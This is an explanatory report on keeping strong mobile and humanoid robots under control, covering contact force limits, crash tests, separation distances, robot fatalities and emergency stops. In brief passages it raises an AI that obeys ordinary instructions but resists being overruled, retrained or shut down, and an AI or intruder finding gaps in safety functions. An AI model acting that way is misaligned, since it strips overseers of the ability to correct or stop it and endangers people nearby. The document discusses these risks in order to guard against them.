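# Can robots stronger than people be kept under control, and what evidence would show it?

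## What it means to control a robot stronger than a person

A mobile robot moves around under its own power and does physical work. Some have wheels, some have four legs, and most humanoids have two. Many of these robots can injure a person, and some can overpower one. Until recently, nearly all strong robots were fixed arms behind fences in factories. Developers are now putting strong mobile robots alongside workers in warehouses and factories, and some plan to sell humanoids for the home. The question is whether people can keep these robots under control, and what evidence would show that they can.

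A machine can be far stronger than a person and still be under control. People mostly control tower cranes, cars and lathes without having to overpower them. Bolts hold the lathe in place, and a guard covers the chuck, the part that grips and spins the workpiece. The crane driver lifts only what the load chart allows, over ground that the site manager has cleared. A car has brakes, a licensed driver and a road that pedestrians mostly stay off. Control in this ordinary sense does not prevent all harm. Countries continue to license cars even though they kill more than a million people a year.

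A small, weak robot can also be dangerous, for example if its gripper holds a blade. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter that the US workplace-safety regulator wrote for its inspectors, warns that some very dangerous applications use harmless-looking robots that can carry only 3 kilograms.

### What is different about these robots

Factories control an ordinary robot arm largely by knowing where it can go. The arm's maximum space, in OSHA's terms, is the volume that its parts and load could sweep at full stretch. Limiting devices, which stop all motion independently of the robot's program, reduce this to a restricted space, and a fence or a scanner protects the people outside. When a worker has to step inside to teach the arm a new task, it moves at less than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the worker holds a three-position switch in the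 middle position. The arm stops if the worker lets go of the switch or clenches it in fright.

A mobile robot has no such fixed space. Its danger zone moves with it through the same aisles and doorways that people use. It also starts moving without anyone at the controls, unlike a crane or a car with a driver.

The larger difference is where the movements come from. An engineer programs a conventional arm step by step, and OSHA calls the resulting movement predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, though a rarely used step in a complex program can still surprise workers. Many newer mobile robots instead use a robot model, a large AI model trained to turn camera images and instructions into plans or movements. Developers commonly start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots. The finished robot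 computes its movements on the spot, so nobody has written down what it will do when it meets a wet floor or a crawling child. This also makes it useful, because a machine that could only repeat known movements could do little in a cluttered building full of people.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot acting as intended 99% of the time and making 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Most would presumably be harmless, such as a dropped towel or a missed grasp. But if one mistake in 10,000 injured somebody, the robot would hurt a person about every hundred days, and a fleet of a hundred would hurt about one person a day. The 99% figure is illustrative, not measured, but the calculation shows why a safety engineer would not want to rely on the model getting things right.

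Some robots are teleoperated, meaning a person controls them directly from a distance, usually watching through their cameras. Human judgement guides the movements, but control depends on the network connection and on what the cameras show.

### How many there are

The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025. Few of them raise the control problem in its new form. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes most robots in Chinese factories as fixed, single-purpose machines. Humanoids are far rarer. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put humanoid shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. The firm's third-quarter count, reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), brings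 the year's total to more than 38,000 by the end of September.

These counts are rough. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 shipments worldwide, while Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report an industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid.

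Shipment totals also overstate how many robots could overpower an adult. More than 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's first-half count went into entertainment, research and the production of training data, where small models are popular, and under a fifth went into manufacturing or logistics. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries a release from the robotics federation, reports that only about 7,000 humanoids taller than 140 centimetres were sold in 2025, and that most current uses are specialised and often need teleoperation. However, according to Eastmoney, most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places, where the people nearby are untrained and no fence separates them from the robots.

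### Five meanings of "control"

Someone who calls a robot controllable may mean any of at least five things. Any one of these can hold while the other four fail.

- *A person can overpower the robot.* A knee-high delivery robot with no off switch loses its radio link. An adult can pin it to a wall, but nobody can steer it or shut it down, its model resumes the errand whatever anyone tells it, and its load of hot soup scalds a child before anyone can react.
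- *An operator can direct it.* A heavy robot's brakes fail in a narrow corridor. It still turns on command, but nobody can halt it or hold it back, people in its way have no room to step aside, and its model returns to the old route whenever the operator lets go.
- *Someone can stop it.* A robot swings a steel beam along the wrong path, too fast to dodge and too hard to resist, and neither steering commands nor corrections to its model have any effect. The red button still works.
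- *A bystander can avoid harm.* A half-tonne robot creeps across an open yard with its steering and its stop button both dead, while its model sticks to a mistaken plan against all correction. Everyone sees it coming and walks away.
- *The AI accepts correction.* An electrical fault drives an arm at full force towards a technician who has no time to move. The model takes the instruction to stop and issues the right command, but the motors no longer respond to it, or to the stop button.

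Being able to overpower the robot is the most intuitive of these, and Tesla has cited it to reassure people about its humanoid. But people control cranes they can't overpower, and the soup example shows that being able to overpower a robot may not help.

The bystander's sense of control comes from car safety. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability of drivers or others nearby to avoid a particular harm by reacting in time. Engineers grade each dangerous situation rather than the machine as a whole. A situation is simply controllable if at least 99% of people would avoid the harm, and difficult to control if fewer than 90% would. The grade also depends on who is there. A slow robot that every warehouse worker can sidestep may still trap someone who uses a walking frame.

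Accepting correction, which AI researchers often call corrigibility, is the sense of control that concerns them most. It differs from following directions, because an AI may carry out every ordinary instruction and still resist when people try to overrule it, retrain it or switch it off.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems through their inputs, has a narrower use of the word. There a system is controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other. Balancing on two legs is a good example. Treat the robot as an upright pendulum with its mass at height *h*, leaning by a small angle θ, and let *u* be the correction that the motors supply. Then

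θ″ = (*g*/*h*) θ + *u*,

where θ″ is the acceleration of the lean and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With the right *u*, the motors can produce any small lean at any rate of lean, so the system is controllable in the mathematical sense. Now set *u* to zero, as a power cut would. For a mass one metre up, the lean soon doubles every fifth of a second or so, and the robot hits the floor. The definition is also silent on who supplies the inputs. An intruder who has taken over a robot may find it perfectly controllable.

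A more useful definition is that a strong robot among people is controllable if they can direct it, stop it and keep it from doing harm, including when something has failed. Keeping control after a failure is the most demanding part. Every example in the list above involves a fault or a bad plan, so control that works only when nothing has gone wrong would have helped little in those cases.

### Hazards, risks and safety functions

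Safety engineers use standard terms to describe the dangers of a robot and how to control them. A hazard is anything that could cause harm. When a robot carries a 15-kilogram box past a packing table, the hazards include the box, which could fall, the moving arm, and the gap between the arm and a shelf, which could close on a hand. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so a bruised shin every week and a fractured skull once in a thousand years both count. Engineers reduce risk by changing the design (using a lighter arm, for example), adding protective devices, and warning and training people. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable.

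A safety function is a part of the control system that exists only to prevent injury. One function might cap this robot's speed near the table. Another might halt the robot when a scanner detects a leg in its path, and engineers call this kind of halt a protective stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, typically by pressing a red button. It works only if somebody has noticed the danger and can reach the button in time, so it can back up the automatic functions but cannot replace them.

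Both kinds of stop are meant to bring the robot to a safe state, one that it can maintain and in which it can no longer injure anyone. A lathe is in a safe state once its spindle stops. But a dynamically stable robot, which stays upright only by constant active balancing, needs power even to stand still, so switching it off can itself create a hazard.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the case for thinking that strong robots are controllable takes a fairly simple form. People can keep a strong robot under control if:

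1. something limits its contact with people to what they can bear, or keeps people out of its reach;
2. it can always reach a safe state;
3. the functions that ensure this are reliable and do not depend on the AI;
4. neither the AI nor an intruder can defeat those functions, or do harm within the movements that they permit; and
5. evidence shows all this for the actual operating conditions, meaning the places, tasks, people and surroundings in which the robot will work.

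The strategy for controlling a robot stronger than a person is the same as for a lathe, where a few simple, dependable mechanisms protect people from the machine. The person does not have to be stronger than the robot, and the robot's model can make a hundred mistakes a day if those mechanisms stop the ones that would hurt someone. No mechanism works every time, so "always" and "reliable" can't be taken literally. Engineers state a probability of dangerous failure, and then argue about whether it is low enough.

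How hard each premise is to meet depends on the robot and the place. A warehouse can rope off an aisle to keep people away from a robot, but a home robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them. Its makers must instead limit the force of contact, so they need to know how much force each part of the body can take. A wheeled robot can usually brake and stay put, whereas a two-legged robot in mid-stride may be unable to reach a safe state.

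The premise about the AI and the intruder fits least well with traditional safety engineering. Speed limits and scanners deal with movement and contact, so a robot could slowly and gently set a pan of boiling water at the edge of a table, within a toddler's reach, without breaking any limit. Unlike an ordinary fault, an intruder looks for gaps in the protection, and a capable AI with a badly specified task might find one too. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

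Cars would fail this argument's test, because nothing limits the force with which a fast car hits a pedestrian, and on a country lane nothing keeps the pedestrian out of reach. It is partly fair to object that the argument therefore asks too much, since its premises are meant to be sufficient for control, and a machine that misses one of them may still do tolerably little harm. But people know roughly how much harm cars do from a century of accident records, and most cars still have a licensed driver who is responsible for what happens. A new model of humanoid has no such record, and often no driver.

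The argument therefore depends heavily on evidence. A robot could meet the other four premises without anyone being able to tell, and a thousand hours without incident in one warehouse are weak evidence that it would be safe in a kitchen with children. Engineers in other dangerous industries handle this by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

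## How hard a robot may hit a person and how far away it must stay

A strong robot can meet the first premise if it touches people no harder than they can bear, or if something keeps them out of its reach. Engineers have worked on both for decades, mostly for factory arms, and can calculate the permitted speed or the necessary distance with a few lines of arithmetic. The results depend heavily on who the person is, what the robot is holding and what is behind the person, all of which change when a robot leaves the factory.

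### What does the damage in a collision

Force is how hard the robot pushes, measured in newtons. A one-kilogram bag of sugar presses on a table with about 10 newtons. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, so a needle can injure someone with a push that would be harmless from a thumb. The energy of a moving robot quadruples when its speed doubles, and in a collision the person's flesh and bone absorb some of that energy.

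Effective mass is the mass that a body seems to have at the point of contact, which can differ greatly from its weight on a scale. When a person slaps a table, the effective mass is mainly that of the hand and forearm, but when someone falls on an outstretched arm, it includes most of the body. The effective masses of a robot arm and the person it hits also depend on their posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, note that a man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms but counts as 2 in the usual body model, because part of the upper arm moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kilograms, the weight of the whole body, because people can't swing a leg out of the way while standing on it.

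The risk of injury also depends on whether the person can move. In a free impact, the body recoils, the contact lasts a fraction of a second, and some of the energy goes into pushing the person away. In clamping, a wall, a table or another part of the robot holds the body in place, so the tissue absorbs all of the energy, and the motors may keep pushing afterwards.

### Limits based on pain

The main contact limits set a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body, and a robot must stay within both. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published them in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066. In 2025 it moved them into ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations. According to Zanella and colleagues, the limits were unchanged in the move.

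The limits are based on the onset of pain rather than serious injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed a blunt metal probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limit for the chest is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase. Tissue tolerates brief loads better, so the standard doubles the limit for contacts shorter than half a second, to 280 newtons for the chest.

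The limits for the skull, forehead and face do not double for brief blows, so the forehead's limit stays at 130 newtons. This is partly because the forehead is six times as stiff as the chest in the standard's body model, so it gives less and the force rises faster. The head is also light, it contains the brain and the eyes, and the bones of the face break easily.

Pain is a sensible thing to guard against even in a machine that could kill. It begins before injury does, so a robot that doesn't hurt anyone should not injure anyone either. A worker may also get bumped many times in a career, and there is little other evidence on which to base a limit. Zanella and colleagues point out that injury figures come mainly from cadavers, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents. Those show when a skull cracks, but they are a poor guide to when a bruise forms in a living person.

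The drawback of these limits is that they are based on the pain reported by healthy adult volunteers in Mainz. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, likewise covers workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. It has no figures for a toddler, or for an 85-year-old with thin skin and brittle ribs. ISO began revising the contact limits in June 2025, under the project title *Collaborative Safety*, but for now a company that wants to sell a strong robot for the home has no equivalent table to design to.

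### What the crash tests found

The best-known evidence on injury predates these limits and comes from crash tests by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reported in *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009). At the German automobile club's test centre, a 14-kilogram lightweight arm struck a standard car-crash dummy at 0.2 to 2 metres a second. Instruments recorded the loads on the dummy's head, neck and chest, and every injury score fell within the lowest quarter of the range that car testers colour green. The same arm then hit a human volunteer on the head at up to 1.5 metres a second, and on the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7, without causing injury.

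The team then tested industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms, which hit a simplified dummy head. The largest robot's injury scores were hardly different from those of the 235-kilogram robot, although it weighed ten times as much. At 2 metres a second, the chance of a serious head injury was at most about 0.15% by the car industry's measure.

This happens because a head that is free to move only has to be brought up to the robot's speed. Once the robot is much heavier than the head, extra mass adds almost nothing to the force. Haddadin and colleagues calculate that an effective mass of 17 kilograms already produces 90% of the greatest possible force. They compare being hit by an extremely heavy robot to running into a wall at the same speed, and 2 metres a second is a brisk walking pace.

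Speed mattered much more. The chance of serious injury from the 2,350-kilogram robot rose to 1.2% at 2.9 metres a second and 3.6% at 3.7 metres a second.

These results are only partly reassuring, because the car industry's measure mainly separates life-threatening head injuries from less serious ones. The forces in the tests reached thousands of newtons, enough to break facial bones. Using the most pessimistic stiffness in the medical literature, Haddadin and colleagues calculate that a heavy robot could fracture most of the facial and skull bones they examined at 0.5 to 1 metre a second, slower than a stroll, though the forehead would withstand impacts up to about 2 metres a second.

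A robot's blow is much more dangerous when the person's head is clamped, because the head can't recoil and the force keeps rising with the robot's mass. Haddadin and colleagues simulated each robot hitting the upper jaw of a clamped head at 2 metres a second and braking as hard as it could on contact. The jaw breaks at about 660 newtons. The lightweight arm reached 1,200 newtons, the 54-kilogram robot 2,200, the 235-kilogram robot 5,100 and the largest 23,600. They consider death possible with the heaviest robots.

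Clamping can also make a slow, light robot dangerous. When an arm is almost straight, a modest effort at the joint produces a very large force at the end, a little like a car jack. The lightweight arm could break a trapped jaw this way while barely moving. A humanoid's nearly straight leg has much the same geometry.

Many arms can detect a collision from an unexpected load on their joints, then stop or pull back. In simulation this prevented the slow crushing. It didn't help with a fast blow to a head that was free to move, because the force peaked and passed within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the motors could take any energy out of the arm. Soft padding did help with that kind of blow. So a robot that works among people needs a speed limit that applies before any contact, as well as a quick release afterwards.

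### Working out a safe speed

ISO/TS 15066 turns its force limits into speed limits with a simple model. The robot and the body part are two masses, and the tissue between them is a spring. The robot arrives at speed *v* and compresses the spring until both masses are moving together, which is the moment when the force peaks. By then the pair has lost ½μ*v*² of its energy of motion. Here μ is the reduced mass, a combination of the two effective masses:

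1/μ = 1/*m*_human + 1/*m*_robot.

The spring has taken up the lost energy. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*, so

*E* = *F*²/2*k* = ½μ*v*², and therefore *v* = *F*/√(μ*k*).

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 20 kilograms hits someone in the chest. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the standard's values for the chest, which are a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. Doubling the force limit for a brief impact gives 280 newtons. The reduced mass of the robot and chest together is 13.3 kilograms, and the highest permitted speed is about 0.49 metres a second, around a third of walking pace.

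At that speed the robot carries about 2.4 joules. About 1.6 joules go into compressing the chest by 11 millimetres, and the rest remains as kinetic energy of the robot and person moving together. The force peaks about 36 milliseconds after first contact.

The 20 kilograms is the robot's effective mass, which the standard estimates as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. It could describe an arm with 30 kilograms of moving parts holding a 5-kilogram box. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, call the estimate simplified and inaccurate, because the true figure depends on posture and direction. A humanoid that walks into someone with its whole body could have a much higher effective mass than an arm.

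The same formula gives the highest speeds for other cases, including a robot ten times as heavy and a person with a wall behind them:

| Contact | Force limit | Robot of 20 kg effective mass | Robot of 200 kg effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.49 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Chest, against a wall | 140 N | 0.20 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Forehead, free to recoil | 130 N | 0.18 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
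| Forehead, against a wall | 130 N | 0.08 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

These speeds follow the same pattern as the crash tests. Making the robot ten times heavier barely changes the permitted speed for a forehead that is free to move, and lowers it by a little over a third for a chest that is free to move. When the forehead or chest is against a wall, the same increase in mass lowers the permitted speed by two thirds. The wall rows treat the body as immovable, as Zanella and colleagues recommend, and use the limits for sustained contact. Keeping to these speeds is not enough, because they limit only the initial blow. The robot must also be unable to keep pushing on the chest with more than 140 newtons.

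For a healthy adult who can recoil, these limits probably leave a good margin before injury. If the arm that hit the DLR volunteer had an effective mass of about 4 kilograms, as it did in the head tests, its speed limit for striking the chest under the model would have been about 0.9 metres a second. It struck at three times that speed without causing injury. However, this evidence comes from only one volunteer and one smooth, light arm.

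Keeping this safety margin makes robots slower. Zanella and colleagues worked out limits for a small commercial arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms. If it is certain that the arm can only touch a person's chest and that the person can step back, the arm may move at about 1.5 metres a second on average. If neither is certain, every movement has to be treated as a possible blow to a trapped face, and the limit drops to 0.10 metres a second. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to use cameras and software to detect where people are and allow more speed when the way looks clear, but safety then depends on how often the detection fails.

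A robot can also be too weak to hurt anyone. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes a new category in ISO 10218-1 called Class I. The moving parts of a Class I robot weigh no more than 10 kilograms, its tool moves at no more than 0.25 metres a second and it can push with no more than 50 newtons, even when none of its safety functions are working. That is less than the force at which pain began in any part of the body tested in the Mainz study. But a robot needs about 150 newtons just to hold up a 15-kilogram box, so a humanoid that does warehouse work can't qualify.

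### Where the calculation fails

The force limits assume blunt contact. A 140-newton push through a square centimetre of padded casing is at the pain threshold for the chest. The same push through a screwdriver tip of perhaps 4 square millimetres produces 25 times the pressure and will probably break the skin. Bressler's *Are cobots really safe and easy to use?* gives the example of a force-limited arm that holds a knife. No force limit can make that arm safe to touch, because a force too low to cut a worker would also be too low to cut anything else.

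So the limits apply to a robot together with whatever it is holding, which for a general-purpose robot may change from a cushion to a bread knife. ISO acknowledged part of this problem in 2025, when it stopped using the term "collaborative robot". Now only an application, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job in a particular place, can count as collaborative.

ISO/TS 15066 is also unclear about how to treat a person with a wall behind them. Kirschner and colleagues found that it defines contact subject to the stricter force limit in one place by whether the body is trapped, and in another by whether it is trapped for an extended time. If a robot strikes a trapped hand and springs back at once, the contact meets the first definition but not the second. Guidance from an Austrian testing company, which they quote, can be read as treating this contact as a brief impact, for which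 twice the force is permitted. Two competent engineers could therefore set different limits for the same robot, one of them too high for a trapped hand.

The model also covers only collisions, but a care robot would spend much of its day in sustained contact with people. Helping someone out of bed means pressing on their ribs, shoulders and arms for many seconds, and that person is often frail and can't pull away. Zanella and colleagues write that current standards have paid little attention to sustained contact, which can strain muscles and joints without exceeding a collision limit.

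### Keeping people at a distance

If contact would do too much harm, people have to stay out of the robot's reach. A fence is the simplest way to keep them out, usually with a gate that cuts the power when somebody opens it. This works well for an arm with a fixed base. A warehouse can also fence off a whole area for mobile robots, but then its workers can't use that area.

Without a fence, the robot has to notice people and stop before they arrive. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops when the gap becomes too small. The minimum gap has to cover the distance that both parties travel before the robot is at rest. If the person walks at speed *w* and the robot moves at *v*, reacts after a time *r* and then brakes evenly for a time *b*, the distance is

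*S* = *w*(*r* + *b*) + *vr* + ½*vb*.

The person keeps walking throughout. The robot continues at full speed until it reacts, and while braking it covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time.

When a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the usual design figure, towards a robot that approaches at 1 metre a second and reacts in 0.2 seconds, the minimum gap depends on how long the robot takes to brake. If it brakes in half a second, the person covers 1.12 metres and the robot 0.45 before it stops, so the gap must be about 1.6 metres. If it brakes in two seconds, the person covers 3.52 metres and the robot 1.2, so the gap must be about 4.7 metres.

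Designers then add margins to the required separation because sensors measure distance imperfectly, a person may stretch out an arm before the sensor detects it, and the robot's arms can reach towards the person. A two-legged robot could also fall towards the person.

Most of the required distance is the ground a person covers while the robot is stopping, so slowing the robot down reduces it only a little. If the robot that needs two seconds to stop halves its speed but still takes two seconds, the required distance falls only from 4.7 metres to 4.1. Shortening the stopping time reduces the distance far more, which favours wheels with good brakes over legs that must take another step or two. If the person runs at 3 metres a second, the quick-stopping robot needs about 2.6 metres and the slow-stopping one 7.8.

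Distances like these are workable in a warehouse with wide aisles, although the robot will spend a lot of time standing still. In a kitchen four metres across, a robot that must stay 4.7 metres away from people would have to stop whenever anyone walked in, and it could not hand anyone a cup. Safety in a home therefore has to depend mainly on limiting how hard the robot can hit someone, and there are no agreed limits for children or frail people.

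### How industrial robots have killed people

Factories have kept people and robots apart for more than half a century, and past deaths show how this separation fails. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts three early cases. In one, in 1979, an automated transfer vehicle at a Ford plant in Michigan crushed Robert Williams from behind while he was fetching parts by hand from a storage rack. In another, in 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a robot's safety fence. Opening the gate would have cut the power. He then switched the robot on by accident, and its arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to turn it off.

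The third man, an operator at an American die-casting plant, crossed a safety rail in 1984 to clean up scrap metal, three weeks after a one-week course in robotics. He apparently thought the back end of the robot was safe, but it clamped him against a fixed pole and killed him. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985), a report from the US public-health agency, found that neither he nor his fellow workers seemed to have recognised the danger of the pole.

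*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the most complete count for the United States. Layne, who works at NIOSH, the federal institute for research on workplace safety, searched the narratives in the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 34 and mobile ones for seven. In 32 cases the robot struck or crushed the victim while moving under its own power.

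At least 24 of the 41 victims died during maintenance. The records describe the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These are brief jobs in which a worker reaches in to get the line going again and the robot resumes its cycle. This happens with mobile robots too. One worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again.

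Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. That suggests that deaths per robot fell, although the death count covers only the United States and the keyword search behind it will have missed some cases.

Newer figures cover injuries rather than deaths. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care and at most a week off work, and the yearly number of claims fell by about half over the period. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) identified 77 accidents in severe injury reports to the federal regulator between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mostly took off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved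 in 23 of the accidents and mostly broke legs and feet.

On the whole, this is an encouraging record for a dangerous kind of machine. Most of the Ohio claims involved robot arms that shared a workspace with people, so the record isn't limited to fenced machines. But it covers only people at work, about three quarters of both the deaths and the Ohio claims were in manufacturing, and the data end before humanoids arrived in any number. The data therefore can't be used to estimate how often a humanoid in a shop or a home would hurt someone.

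The maintenance deaths are probably the part of the factory record most relevant to household robots. A factory can require workers to cut the power and padlock the switch before they reach into a robot, and people still die because somebody skipped that step. The owner of a household robot won't have been trained to do this, and if a towel jams in the robot's elbow, will very likely pull at it without turning the robot off first.

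### The child at the robot show

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing a pre-programmed kung-fu routine kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a botanical garden in Urumqi, China. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, identifies it as a Unitree G1, which weighs a little over 30 kilograms. The organisers said the boy had no serious injury and did not need to go to hospital. In March, another humanoid had hit a child in the face during a dance performance, also without serious injury.

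According to Kowal, the G1 carried out its routine and the boy was in the way. If so, this could have happened without a malfunction or a bad decision by an AI, because the robot was doing what its operators had set it to do while a child was within reach of its leg.

Limiting the force of contact could not have worked for this show, because the kicks would have been too slow for kung fu. Nobody has published the speed of the foot, but the chest model gives a rough idea of the acceptable speed. A leg with an effective mass of 3 kilograms reaches the adult limit of 280 newtons at about 1 metre a second, and the limit for a small boy ought to be lower still. An emergency stop doesn't help much either against a kick that is over in a fraction of a second, especially when the robot is balancing on its other leg.

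The remaining safeguard is to keep people at a distance. Small children could have ducked under a rope marking the danger zone. Sensors could stop the routine when someone crossed a line, but for a child running at 3 metres a second, that line would have to be about 2.6 metres from the robot if it can stop in half a second, and nearly 8 metres away if it takes two seconds, plus the length of the robot's leg. A solid barrier that a child can't climb or crawl under, set beyond the furthest point the robot could reach or stumble to, would be cheaper and more dependable. Any factory would put one around a machine that swings a 30-kilogram body through the air, but ISO 10218 did not apply in a garden full of families because it was not a workplace.

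## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

Limits on speed and distance are of little use unless the robot can also stop and stay stopped. The second premise is that it can always reach a safe state. Most machines reach one when someone switches off the power, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over and may land on that person.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, sets out the three categories in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

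- A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop normally has to be category 0 or 1. The standard allows an exception when keeping the power on prevents another hazard, as long as something monitors that the machine is standing still.

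Many motor drives perform a category 0 stop with a function called safe torque off. It blocks the current that turns the motor, while the drive's electronics can stay on.

Cutting the power works well on an arm bolted to the floor. A spring presses each joint's brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open only while the power is on. Lorry parking brakes work the same way, except that air pressure holds them open, so a burst hose applies them. The arm's brakes keep it where it is even if it loses its power, its computer and its network connection, and the floor carries its weight.

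Siemens engineers call a machine like this fail-passive. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that a walking robot has no passive safe state, because its safe state is a balanced stance that its software has to keep producing. Brakes alone don't solve this. Prather and Keller (2025) warn in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report for an IEEE study group, that engineers must generally assume that a humanoid with every joint locked is unstable.

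### How fast and how hard a humanoid falls

The upright pendulum used earlier to describe balance also describes the fall. For a robot that starts at rest with a small lean θ₀ and its centre of mass at height *h*, the lean after a time *t* is

θ(*t*) = θ₀ cosh(*t*/τ), where τ = √(*h*/*g*).

For a centre of mass 0.9 metres up, τ, which sets the pace of the fall, is about 0.3 seconds.

If the power came back partway through, the robot could save itself only by getting a foot under the capture point, the spot on the floor over which it could come to rest. This lies a distance *x* + τ*v* ahead of the ankle, where *x* is how far the centre of mass has moved forward and *v* is its forward speed. In this fall the distance grows as *h*θ₀e^(*t*/τ). Starting from a lean of 2 degrees:

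| Time since the power cut | Lean | Distance to the capture point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2° | 3 cm |
| 0.25 s | 3° | 7 cm |
| 0.5 s | 5° | 16 cm |
| 0.75 s | 12° | 37 cm |
| 1 s | 27° | 85 cm |

A foot that extends 15 centimetres in front of the ankle covers the capture point for just under half a second. Until then the robot could recover by pressing down with its toes. After that it has to take a step, and one second into the fall, that step would have to be longer than an adult's normal step. The robot hits the floor after about 1.4 seconds. These times assume the robot falls like a stiff plank. If the joints go limp, the knees will probably fold first, and the robot will come down sooner and closer to its feet.

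A 70-kilogram robot, which is fairly typical, releases *mgh*, or about 620 joules, in such a fall. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 66 kilograms and 163 centimetres. The arm in the earlier chest example carried 2.4 joules at its highest permitted speed, less than 1/200 of the energy of the fall. An arm with an effective mass of 200 kilograms would have to move at 2.5 metres a second to match the fall, eight times its limit for a chest that is free to recoil.

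The person underneath would absorb only part of the 620 joules, because the floor and the robot's frame take some of the energy. But someone the robot knocks down ends up clamped between it and the floor. An alert adult who sees the robot start to tip probably has time to step aside, but a toddler may not.

There are no good figures for how often humanoids fall on people. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, coded 126 hazardous events from research papers, company demonstrations and online videos, and "fall onto human" was the most common of twelve types (18 events). This count is a reason to worry about falls, but it isn't an injury rate, because nobody knows how many hours the robots were operating or how many similar events went unrecorded.

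### Stopping with the power on

A category 1 stop can prevent a fall by keeping the motors powered until the robot is stable. The robot halts, then sits or kneels before the power goes off. Kneeling lowers its centre of mass and widens its base, so it can stay in that position without power. The stop needs a working balance controller, enough clear floor and a reserve of energy in case the main battery fails.

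Ding and colleagues tested the first half of this, the standing halt, on a Unitree G1 humanoid that was moving small cubes in a 3-by-1.5-metre cell. A light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams, guarded the open side. Detecting an intrusion and sending the stop command to the robot normally took around a tenth of a second. The robot then took between 0.3 and 1 second to come to rest, so the total was about 1.1 seconds at worst, or nearly 1.3 if the wireless message was lost and the robot stopped only after a timeout.

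Ding and colleagues explain that stopping a robot too abruptly can disturb it more than its balance controller can correct, causing the fall the stop was meant to prevent. A robot with one foot in the air generally can't freeze, because it has to put the foot down first. Its stopping time depends on when in the step the command arrives, so designers have to plan for the longest stopping time.

The team also broke the wireless link in four different ways, three times each, and the robot ended up standing every time. This is encouraging, but a robot that falls in 10% of such stops would still pass all twelve trials more than a quarter of the time.

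An emergency stop has to do more than keep the robot upright. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) recorded a G1 humanoid as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it across the work area and put it down. They then simulated an emergency stop from thousands of moments in those recordings. The stop was meant to return the robot to a standing pose with its arms in a default position. It failed from roughly 30% of the moments, mostly while the robot was picking up or placing the object.

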